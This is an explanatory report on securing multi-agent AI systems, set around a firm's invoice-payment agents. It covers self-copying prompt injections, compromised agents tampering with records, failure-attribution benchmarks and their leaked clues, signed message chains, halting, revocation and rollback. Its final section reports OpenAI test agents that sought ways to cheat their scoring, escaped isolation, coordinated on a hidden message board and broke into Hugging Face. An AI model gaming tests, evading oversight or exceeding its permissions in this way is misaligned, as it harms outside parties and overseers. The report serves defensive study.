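Bajaj and colleagues say that sensitivity to order persists or grows with scale, but in their results it falls by more than half. The main text gives narrower ranges for the two Llama models than the appendix does, about 28 points for the small model and 14 for the large one, but that is still a drop of about half.

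The larger Llama model was also better at distinguishing between applicants with low and high credit scores when the four agents gave their opinions independently and a fifth agent acted as judge. It approved 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores, while the small model approved nearly everyone, including 95% of those with low scores and all of those with high scores.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether more capable models help. In Kim and colleagues' tests, they performed better across the arrangements. In the hop-by-hop attacks by Laws and colleagues, a false intermediate result misled teams running GPT-6.1 Sol about half as often as teams running a smaller Qwen model, though ordinary mistakes may account for some of the difference. But Triedman and colleagues found that a stronger orchestrator was sometimes easier to hijack with a false error. Stronger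 models probably make fewer mistakes, but another copy of the same model may be poor at catching the ones they do make.

The loan experiment used models from 2024, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but its lesson about order is still useful. The firm could have the ledger and approval agents each decide whether a bank account is genuine before either sees the other's answer, and send any disagreement to a person. An orchestrator can easily do this by asking them separately. A hop-by-hop run would need a design change, because each agent normally receives everything the earlier agents reported.

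### Instructions that copy themselves

Agents spread a false claim because they find it useful, but they spread a self-copying instruction because it includes a command to repeat it. The planted text contains instructions to do something for the attacker and to include the whole text in the agent's next message. Each agent that obeys passes the text one step further from the original document.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of a planted instruction spreading through a group of agents. The attack could steal data or spread false information, and it worked even when agents didn't share all their messages. The paper's defence labels messages from other agents so that the receiver is less likely to treat them as the user's orders. This labelling significantly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards.

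Suppose a supplier's email contains a self-copying instruction, and any agent that reads it repeats it half the time (an invented figure). With an orchestrator, the instruction would reach the payment agent only if the mail agent and then the orchestrator repeated it, a 25% chance. If a check on the orchestrator cut its repeat rate to 10%, the chance would fall to 5%. But an infected orchestrator could pass the instruction to every worker.

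In a hop-by-hop run, the chance might be higher, because agents forward all the work completed so far. Once the mail agent has included the text in its report, later agents may pass it on to the payment agent without obeying it. The instruction would then need to copy itself only once, so the chance would be 50%. If each agent instead rewrote the earlier reports, three agents would each have to keep the text, and the chance would be 12.5%.

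These calculations show which handoffs matter, but real agents won't all repeat the text at the same rate. Xie and colleagues planted false claims rather than instructions to copy, so their comparisons can't supply the actual rates. A model that recognises and refuses planted orders might still accept a plausible false statement. TAMAS tested a more similar attack, in which orders planted in a tool's output succeeded about half as often under an orchestrator. However, it measured only whether agents carried out the orders, not whether they passed them on.

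Making agents more suspicious can interfere with their legitimate work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a group in which an attacker controlled one agent and used it to spread malicious instructions to the others. They tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having dealt safely with a malicious instruction. Both kinds of defence reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at working together. At the firm, a suspicious payment agent might refuse a legitimate request to pay a supplier early.

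The firm could partly avoid that drawback by having a program enforce the fixed fields suggested earlier for the mail agent's reports. The program would reject anything that didn't fit a field's expected format, so it wouldn't have to decide whether an instruction was suspicious. It would also discard harmless remarks, such as a note that two deliveries share one invoice, so a clerk would have to read those.

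## Whether the record shows what happened and who was responsible

Checks on messages won't catch everything, and the firm may first hear of a bad payment when Acme Paper complains that its money never arrived. Someone then has to work out what went wrong from the execution trace. They can do this only if the trace is complete, the firm has reason to trust it, and they can identify the cause from the events it lists.

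A log kept by the orchestrator helps make the record complete, but a compromised orchestrator could leave out its own order to skip the approval agent. Even a complete and accurate log may not make the cause obvious.

### What a complete record contains

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with unusually full traces. For each step, the trace records the agent's name, everything it received and produced, and the raw logs of any tools it used. Each trace also includes the agents' configurations and the system's design and code.

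An earlier collection recorded only what the agents produced. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined its 184 failures and found that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of them. At the firm, such a log might record that the approval agent approved the payment, but not whether the agent had seen the new account number.

They then removed parts of their own traces and asked a language model to name the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong.

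| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configurations or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The model also had the correct answer to each task, which the firm might not have. Without the answer, accuracy on full traces fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. When the model had the answer, letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy slightly, from 30% to 33%. The firm could rerun its system this way with a dummy bank account.

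### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earlier collection, Who&When, which contains failures from 127 systems. For each failure, experts labelled the decisive error, the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took three people 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

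Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to identify the agent and the step at fault. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, at 53.5%, but it found the right step only 8.7% of the time, below the 11.6% expected from random guesses. Going step by step was best for finding the step, at 14.2%, but it identified the right agent only 32.1% of the time.

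Of the 184 failures, 58 came from Magentic-One, which uses an orchestrator, so we can use them to judge how much an orchestrator's log helps. On Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the step that caused the failure.

Methods have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which starts from the wrong result and works backwards through the information each step used. It marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It then selects up to four possible causes and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The table compares methods that used GPT-4o and were not given the correct answers.

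| Method | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | Generated teams, agent | Generated teams, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once, 2025 | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step, 2025 | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| EMFA, 2026 | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is a large improvement, but EMFA still picks the wrong step in two-thirds of the Magentic-One failures. It beats the next best method there by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. It also did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, so a newer model doesn't guarantee better diagnosis.

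Other methods from 2026 score higher on different sets of failures. *BLADE* (2026) finds the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five sets. In the same tests, a model that was simply given the whole log found the right step 52.0% of the time. Researchers had planted some of the errors behind those failures, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

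Giving the model less to read can also help. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces handoffs and repeated details back from the final result and shows the model mainly the steps they connect. In its four main tests, it found the right step slightly more often than the most accurate competing method while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. One set of logs averaged 156 steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also filters the trace first, which raised another method's step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points to 50.0%.

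The orchestrator's own mistakes may be the hardest to trace. In TraceElephant, Magentic-One's failures mostly began early, when the orchestrator was planning and assigning work. The model found the right step for only 8% of errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. If the firm's orchestrator left the account check out of its plan, an investigator might notice only that the payment agent sent the money.

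Looking for patterns across many runs is more reliable than diagnosing a single failure. All three 2025 methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual failures. The firm might therefore learn that its ledger agent needs repair without being able to explain a particular payment.

### Whose mistake counts

Which agent is responsible also depends on the definition of responsibility. Suppose the mail agent misreads an account number, and the approval agent, whose job includes checking the number, approves the payment anyway. Under the definition in Who&When, the mail agent is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have made the payment go through correctly. Under TraceElephant's definition, the approval agent would be responsible, because the system could still have recovered until that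 agent failed to check the number.

The firm can use the first answer to find where the error entered and the second to find which safeguard failed. It needs to fix both, so a report that names only one agent is incomplete.

People who follow the same instructions still disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked these steps for each failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one person. Some answers scored as wrong in these benchmarks may therefore be reasonable.

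### When a test gives away the answer

High scores can also come from clues unrelated to diagnosis. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such clues in Who&When Pro, a later collection in which researchers planted an error in each run. In one game-playing system, planting the error also stopped the agent from recording its reasoning afterwards. Picking the last step with any recorded reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, without reading the reasoning itself. GPT-4.1, which read the trace, scored 58.8%.

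Models trained on these labels learned to use this clue and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of models without this training fell by at most 9. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution scores on them are already near the maximum, and clues like this may be one reason the scores are so high.

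The usual position of errors in a run can also be a clue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies this clue as the main distortion in step accuracy and reports how much better a method does than a guess based on position alone.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. On another collection, a simple classifier given only the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A firm that tests its auditing software with planted false invoices should therefore also test it on real past mistakes.

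### A chain of signed messages

An attribution method relies on the record it receives, and in a hop-by-hop system the agents under suspicion write that record. The attacks that Laws and colleagues tested on AgentNet included tampering with the list of completed work. They propose a protocol that uses two standard cryptographic tools to make such changes detectable.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a message. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and finding two messages with the same hash is practically impossible. A digital signature shows who approved a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

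The protocol works like this:

1. The user writes the task, a list of agents allowed to work on it and a deadline, gives the task a unique number, and signs the whole message.
2. The first agent does its part. It writes a message with its result, the remaining work, the time, the step number and the next agent's name, and copies in the user's task number, deadline and list of agents.
3. It adds the hash of the previous message, signs its own message, and sends the next agent the entire chain so far.
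4. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes, confirms that the user's conditions haven't changed, and refuses any step it has already handled. If every check passes, it does its part and extends the chain.
5. The last agent signs the result and returns it to the user with the full chain.
6. If the user suspects a problem, an auditor repeats the checks on the whole chain. A language model then reads the messages for misconduct that broke no rule of the protocol.

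Each hash ties a message to the one before it, so an agent cannot remove or reorder earlier messages without being detected. When a task splits into parallel parts, a message can carry the hashes of all the messages it builds on.

### A ledger agent that changes the task

Suppose the clerk asks for Acme Paper's invoice to be paid, and only the mail, ledger and payment agents take part. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

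| Message | Signed by | Sent to | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clerk | Mail agent | Request to pay Acme Paper | none | 7c2e |
| 1 | Mail agent | Ledger agent | Invoice details, order still to check | 7c2e | b91a |
| 2 | Ledger agent | Payment agent | Report of a match, payment still to make | b91a | 40d8 |
| 3 | Payment agent | Clerk | Confirmation of payment | 40d8 | e653 |

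A compromised ledger agent edits message 0 so that it names Apex Supplies, a company the attacker owns. The edited message has a new hash, say 03fd, but message 1 still contains the original hash, 7c2e. The clerk's signature no longer matches the edited message either. To hide the change, the ledger agent would have to forge signatures from both the clerk and the mail agent. The payment agent detects the mismatch and refuses to pay.

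The agents can save a little time by checking only the clerk's signature and that of the agent that sent them the task. The payment agent would then still notice a change to message 0, but it could miss a change to the mail agent's report in message 1, and the auditor would find that change only later. Laws and colleagues recommend checking the full chain, since it takes almost no extra time.

A cleverer ledger agent would leave message 0 alone and write in its own message that the remaining work is to pay Apex Supplies. Every signature and hash would then be valid, so the payment agent might pay. But the ledger agent would have signed an instruction that contradicts the clerk's request, and couldn't later deny sending it. The chain also includes the clerk's original message, so the payment agent could notice the contradiction before paying if it compares the two.

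### Why two agents share the blame

When the payment agent rejects the edited chain, the auditor can't tell which agent is lying. The ledger agent may have sent a bad chain, or the payment agent may have damaged a good one and falsely accused the ledger agent. The ledger agent's signature doesn't settle this, because it covers only that agent's own message. Without a trustworthy witness to the exchange, the auditor attributes the fault to the link between the two agents and lists both as suspects.

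The auditor handles missed deadlines the same way. It collects the longest valid chain from the agents and blames both the last sender and the agent that should have replied. Over many runs, a dishonest agent should appear in bad links with several partners, while each honest agent also has a record of clean exchanges. The auditor can blame a single agent when the evidence is in a signed message, such as one that gives a different deadline from the clerk's.

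A dishonest agent can also split the chain. The ledger agent could sign two versions of message 2, sending one to the payment agent and the other to the approval agent. Each version continues a valid chain, and neither recipient knows about the other version. An auditor who obtains both has proof that the ledger agent was dishonest, as with the contradictory signed orders among the generals. If only one branch returns to the clerk, the auditor can ask every permitted agent for the chains it has received, which will reveal any branch that reached an honest agent.

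By then, both branches may have acted. To prevent a split, the agents would have to establish that a message is the only version before any of them relies on it, which Laws and colleagues call a fundamental challenge for decentralized systems. The firm could limit the damage with a payment gateway that accepts each task number only once. This would stop a second payment, but the first could still be the fraudulent one.

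### How well the auditor did

Laws and colleagues tested the protocol and auditor on the traces from their 13 attacks. They measured recall, the share of cases in which the suspects included the guilty agent, and precision, which also falls when the auditor names an innocent one. If the auditor names two suspects and one is guilty, it scores 100% for recall and 50% for precision.

| Kind of attack | Caught by | Recall | Precision |
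|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the task, tampering with the record, padding the task, self-appointed coordinator | Signatures and hashes, during the run | 100% | 50% |
| Passing on a false intermediate result | Language model, afterwards | 83% | 83% |
| Always choosing the least capable successor | Language model, afterwards | 92% | 92% |
| The other seven | Language model, afterwards | 99–100% | 99–100% |
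| Average of all 13 | | 98% | 83% |

The average precision is lower mainly because four attacks always produced two suspects. Signing and checking took milliseconds in runs that normally lasted about 45 seconds, and the language model added an average of 3.3 seconds for each trace it read.

The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the protocol. The task-rewriting attack edited the user's own message, which signatures protect. An attacker who knew about the signatures would put the change in its own message instead, and catching the change would depend on the language model.

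That model's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. On seven of the attacks, it identified the responsible agent 64% of the time with a prompt adapted from Who&When, and 96% of the time with one that Laws and colleagues wrote for finding malicious agents. Adding a description of each attack raised accuracy only to 97%.

Much of the gap arose because the older prompt was written to find the agent that caused a wrong answer, and some attacks waste money or steal data while leaving the answer correct. When one agent extracted another's memories, the older prompt identified the attacker only 14% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four agents. On the three attacks meant to produce a wrong answer, the two prompts averaged 78% and 94%. Who&When's low scores are for finding honest mistakes and the auditor's 98% is for finding attackers, so neither score shows how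 well the same methods would do at the other task.

### An auditor that always accuses someone

The auditor was prompted to assume that exactly one agent was an adversary and to name one even if none looked malicious. Every trace it received contained an attack, so the results don't provide a false-alarm rate. On an invoice with no attack, this auditor would accuse an innocent agent every time.

Even an auditor with the option to accuse no one might make mostly false accusations. Suppose 5 of 1,000 invoices involve an attack, and the auditor catches 98% of attacks but also accuses someone in 2% of the invoices without one (the 5 and the 2% are invented). It would make about 5 correct accusations and 20 false ones.

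Laws and colleagues reply that the user calls the auditor only after something seems wrong. That is sensible, but it means quieter attacks may never be audited. The auditor caught every theft of memories, yet those attacks barely changed the answers or the running time, so the clerk would have little reason to ask for an audit. A wrong payment would raise suspicion, but it might be an honest mistake. Even without an attacker, the GPT-6.1 Sol teams got 9% of their answers wrong, and an auditor told to find a traitor would accuse an agent over such an error.

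The tests also excluded collusion. If the ledger and payment agents worked together, they could rewrite everything after the mail agent's message and sign it again before the clerk saw it. The chain would still pass every check, because signatures can't reveal a false entry if the agent responsible for it is willing to sign it.

The language model is another weak point. It was GPT-6.1 Sol, the same model used by the agents whose traces it judged, so it may make the same mistakes they do. It also has to read text written by the attacker, which could include instructions aimed at the auditor, such as a planted note blaming the mail agent. None of the 13 attacks included such instructions.

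A signature proves only who sent a message. If a fraudster deceived the mail agent by email, the agent could sign a false account number. The firm could then trace the number through the signed messages only as far as the mail agent, unless it had also kept the email. A signed report that the payment agent paid Acme Paper doesn't prove where the money went, so the firm would also need a receipt from the bank or the gateway.

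### Signing messages to and from an orchestrator

Signatures could also make an orchestrator's log more trustworthy, although Laws and colleagues didn't test this. The orchestrator would sign its instructions, and each worker would sign a report that includes the hash of the instruction it received. A compromised orchestrator couldn't then change the approval agent's "no" to "yes" without being detected. If it ordered a payment without asking for approval, the payment agent would have a signed copy of the order.

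The orchestrator could still leave messages out of its log, so the workers would have to keep their own copies or send copies directly to a separate log. It could also send the workers a misleading summary, but that summary would carry its signature. If the orchestrator forwarded the clerk's signed request, each worker could compare its instructions with that request.

The value of agents' signatures depends on who holds the keys. If all the agents run on one machine, an attacker who takes over that machine can sign as any of them. A firm that owns all its agents may do nearly as well by keeping an ordinary log that they can't edit. Signatures are more useful when a supplier or bank is involved, because it doesn't have to trust the firm's copy of the log.

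### What a full trace reveals

A fuller trace exposes more information to more people and companies. Agents in a hop-by-hop run already see all the work done so far, and with the signed protocol they also see who did each step and when. If a bank's agent came last, the bank would hold a signed copy of the firm's notes on the supplier, and the firm couldn't disown them. An outside auditor also sees everything, and the company that runs the auditor's language model may too.

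A trace as detailed as TraceElephant's would also contain the agents' instructions, the records they looked up and any memories they used. Leaving out the agents' inputs would protect much of this information, but doing so lowered step accuracy from 30% to 19% in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

Keeping no record doesn't protect privacy either. Laws and colleagues point out that without a verifiable record of handoffs, it is hard to tell which agents received sensitive information or where a leak began. If Acme Paper's account details turned up for sale, the firm would want to know which agents had seen them.

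One compromise would be to put only the hash of a sensitive item in the chain and send the item itself to the agents that need it. The owner could later reveal it to an auditor, who would check it against the hash. Account numbers are short enough that someone could find one by hashing every possibility, so the sender would have to combine each one with a long random number before hashing it. Until the owner reveals the details, an auditor can confirm that nobody changed them but can't tell whether they were true.

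## Whether the system can be stopped and restored

The firm may have to act before an audit identifies the agent at fault. It has to notice that something is wrong, halt the work, remove the compromised agent and repair the damage. An arrangement can work well for one of these steps and badly for another.

### Noticing

A crashed agent stops answering, so the others soon find out. It is harder to spot an agent that keeps answering but does bad work, which engineers call a gray failure. *MeshHeal* (2026) looks for gray failures in decentralised networks of agents by reviewing the quality of each agent's output. An orchestrator can do this easily because every result comes back to it. In a hop-by-hop run, only later agents see a result, so nobody reviews the last agent's work unless the clerk does. On a shared board, every agent can read a bad entry, but no agent is assigned to question it.

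Retrying can delay the discovery of a hidden fault. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of sums given to a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent. When a tool failed, the agent did the sum itself and recovered every time, but the recovery rate fell to 70% when the task had a business setting. When an instruction was ambiguous, the agent still got the right final answer in 9 of 30 runs. When a fault stayed hidden, retrying repeated the error and only delayed detection. If someone has corrupted the firm's supplier records, asking the ledger agent to check again will produce the same false match.

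A compromise of the orchestrator is the hardest to detect, because the orchestrator reviews all the other agents. The firm needs at least one alarm that doesn't pass through it, such as a message from the payment gateway to a manager whenever the gateway blocks a payment.

### Halting

Halting an orchestrator can leave its workers running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measures how far agent frameworks fall short of enforcing the control commands they offer, and presents a software gate built to enforce them.

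A halt is more reliable if the workers lose their permissions automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that depend on a heartbeat, a repeated proof that the parent agent is running. When the heartbeat stops, the credentials of every agent below the parent lapse, but those agents can still act for a short time, called the zombie window. If the payment agent's credential lasts 60 seconds after the orchestrator's last heartbeat, and each payment takes two seconds, up to 30 payments could still go out after the clerk halts the orchestrator. A shorter window would reduce that number, but a brief network fault would also stop legitimate payments. A compromised orchestrator could keep sending heartbeats, so the clerk also needs a way to cancel its credential directly.

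Hop-by-hop delegation has no permanent parent to send the heartbeat. The clerk may not know which agent has the task, and a stop message sent to every agent works only on those that obey it. The clerk's own software could send the heartbeat instead, but only the firm's agents would depend on it. The firm can ask a supplier to stop its billing agent but can't force the supplier to do so.

With either central or distributed control, the surest way to stop payments is to close the gateway to the bank account. This works whatever the agents do, though they could still send emails or pass on what they have read.

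### Removing the compromised agent

To remove an agent, the firm has to cancel every permission the agent holds or has passed to others. SAGA's tokens expire by themselves, but a firm under attack may not want to wait for that.

The agents that depend on the suspect agent are also a problem. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) examines whether a security alert about one agent should restrict the agents downstream of it before ordinary credential revocation. The firm could then suspend the payment agent while it investigates the ledger agent, but a false alarm would hold up legitimate payments.

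Revocation is harder when several organisations have granted permissions. *VERA* (2026) sets out five requirements:

- **Precision.** The firm can withdraw one particular grant without cancelling everything the agent is allowed to do.
- **Other grants survive.** An agent that still has permission from another source stays active.
- **No gaps between owners.** An agent that has lost every source of permission stops, even if the losses happened in different organisations.
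- **Independent checking.** Anyone relying on the agent can check its status from signed evidence they already hold.
- **Simultaneous withdrawals.** The system works out the effect of several withdrawals together, because adding up their separate effects can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the firm and a supplier have both authorised the same delivery-checking agent. If only one withdraws its permission, the agent can keep working for the other. If both withdraw, it has to stop. A system that worked out the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would leave the agent running, because neither withdrawal disables it on its own.

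Keeping an agent active through its other grants makes sense when one organisation has simply ended a contract. But when an attacker controls the agent, every owner needs to withdraw its permission, and the firm can withdraw only its own. The rules for telling other organisations are also unfinished. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists a proposed internet standard for global token revocation that was still a draft in February 2026.

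Within one firm, an orchestrator makes it simpler to remove a suspect agent, because it can stop assigning work to that agent. In a hop-by-hop system, each agent has to learn not to choose the suspect one. Agents can route around a bad agent, as AgentNet's do when a connection's weight falls, but *MeshHeal* points out that rerouting doesn't protect the task already under way, and that once the others avoid an agent, they get no new evidence about whether it has recovered. The firm would have to send a repaired ledger agent some test invoices before putting it back into use.

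### Working without it

With one agent gone, the system can continue only if something else can do that agent's job. Suppose each component works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. If all the work depends on one hub, the system can't work more than 99% of the time, however reliable the workers are. Three peers that must all be working do worse:

0.99³ ≈ 97.0%

Now give each of the three steps two interchangeable peers. A step fails only when both of its peers are down, so the system's availability, the share of time it works, is:

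(1 − 0.01²)³ ≈ 99.97%

The table compares these designs with two more that have a hub.

| Design | Availability | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|
| One hub, workers that never fail | 99.00% | 88 |
| Three required peers | 97.03% | 260 |
| Two peers for each of three steps | 99.97% | 2.6 |
| One hub, two workers for each of three steps | 98.97% | 90 |
| Two hubs, two workers for each of three steps | 99.96% | 3.5 |

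The reduction in downtime comes from redundancy, not distribution. Three peers without spares are down for longer than a single hub with spare workers, and adding a second hub removes nearly all of the single hub's disadvantage. This is why PANDA's star topology could survive crashes that stopped Magentic-One.

The calculation fails if the spares share a weakness. If all the agents use one company's language model, and that company's service is down 0.5% of the time, no design in the table can exceed 99.5% availability. Planted text is a worse problem, because switching to a spare mail agent that runs the same model and reads the same mailbox achieves nothing if the spare follows the same instruction, as it probably will.

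A spare payment agent that is always on also gives the attacker another target. If the original and the spare each have a 2% chance of being captured in a year, independently of each other, the attacker has about a 4% chance of capturing at least one. A safer spare would hold no permissions until the firm needed it, use a different model, and start only after someone had removed the malicious email.

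### Going back to a checkpoint

Few designs include a way to restore the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. It warns that this count combines three different operations: correcting what an agent has stored, reversing the finished steps of an incomplete task, and, most rarely, undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

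The simplest method is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the system's state, and return to it after a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working context together with its files and the rest of its environment, so that the two match. It also keeps notes from the failed attempt to help the agent do better next time. After an attack, those notes could carry the attacker's planted instruction back into the clean copy, so the firm would have to check or delete them.

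An orchestrated system can save a checkpoint whenever the hub has received all its workers' results. With distributed control, agents may save at different moments. If the firm restores the ledger agent to 10:00 and the approval agent to 10:05, the approval agent may have a record of a report that the ledger agent has not yet written. If the agents use a shared board, the firm could restore the board, but that would also remove legitimate entries made since the checkpoint.

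Restoring an agent from a checkpoint does not reverse a payment it has already made, and can cause a second one. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a dishonest payee could exploit this. The agent pays, and the payee's confirmation service then crashes the agent. The system restores a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generates a new one, so the bank treats the request as a new transaction.

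*ACRFence* surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call would take effect exactly once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that another study found five kinds of checkpoint failure across five frameworks, including double payment. *ACRFence*'s remedy is to record irreversible actions and check the record after restoring a checkpoint. The firm could similarly have ordinary software give each invoice its reference number and have the gateway record which numbers it has paid, with the agents unable to influence either step.

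Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back revoked permissions. *ACRFence* cites a report of single-use tokens reappearing after someone restored a snapshot of a password-storage system. A firm that returns to an earlier checkpoint should therefore revoke the compromised agent's credentials again.

### Reversing one step at a time

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a different method for databases in 1987. They called it a saga. It divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to groups of agents. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the steps and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on their reversals, the full sequence is:

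*T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, … *C*₂, *C*₁

When step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the reversals from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁. For an invoice, the sequence might be:

| Step | Action | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the order as invoiced | Remove the mark |
| 2 | Set the money aside in the budget | Release it |
| 3 | Send the payment | Ask the recipient to return it |
| 4 | Email the supplier a confirmation | Send a correction |

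If the bank rejects the payment at step 3, the firm releases the money and then removes the mark. If someone discovers the fraud after step 4, the firm also has to try to recover the money from the thief, which may not succeed. The firm can reduce this risk by finishing every check before the payment, since the steps before it are easy to reverse.

SagaLLM records each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and the dependencies between steps, so the system can reverse a step even if the agent that took it is unavailable. An orchestrator is a natural place to keep that record and run the reversals in order. In a hop-by-hop run, the last agent receives the list of completed work and could start the reversals, but a hostile agent might have falsified it. Signed traces would reveal changes to earlier entries. Under either arrangement, the firm shouldn't ask the suspect agent to reverse its own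 work.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, two about a family's Thanksgiving dinner and two about getting guests to a wedding. In one, an accident triples travel times near the airport at 1:00 PM. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived at 12:40. Claude 3.7 recognized the accident but didn't change the driving time. SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by keeping past actions in a log that replanning can't alter.

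The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng present example schedules without success rates, and none of the test problems involves an attacker. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call GPT-o1's schedule feasible. The tests were about planning, so they don't show whether SagaLLM could reverse real bookings or payments.

### What nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, whoever repairs it must already have the authority to write that state back, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state.

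Under the last condition, a leak can't be repaired. If the mail agent sends a stranger the firm's supplier list, deleting the message doesn't erase what the stranger has learned. The firm can only limit the consequences, for example by warning its suppliers. A completed payment fails the second condition unless the firm can take the money back. Speed also matters, because staff may act on a false report, by shipping goods or signing a contract, before anyone corrects it.

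Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real tools for agents into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 333 in the safest class, which covers tools that only read. Of the tools that do more than read, 115 (57%) went into the least reversible class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and the reviewed rating matched the draft for only 75 tools and was higher for 67 of the other 73.

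Even an exact restoration can do harm. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved both people's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created could also delete a row that someone had added later. If the firm restores its supplier register to Monday's version on Thursday, it will lose three days of honest updates along with the fraudster's.

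There doesn't seem to be a controlled experiment that puts the same compromised agent into different arrangements and measures how well each recovers, although one may exist. PANDA's crash tests come closest, but they involved no attacker and no damage to undo.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards off, on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety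 organisation.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised inside a software installation service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test scored them.

The dates below come from Wijk and colleagues and from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026.

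| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the tests and decide not to stop them. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have gained administrator access to the software service. They rebuild it, which erases the agents' messages. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July. |
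| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containing them. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models that did most of the work, finding one last version on 29 July. |

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier but missed and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff had seen the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says its importance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI now says a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would have paged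 its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Staff were also slow to halt the tests, beginning about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week, and OpenAI hadn't ended it. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity then fell sharply, but because so many agents stopped together, nobody can tell how much the loss of the coordinators contributed.

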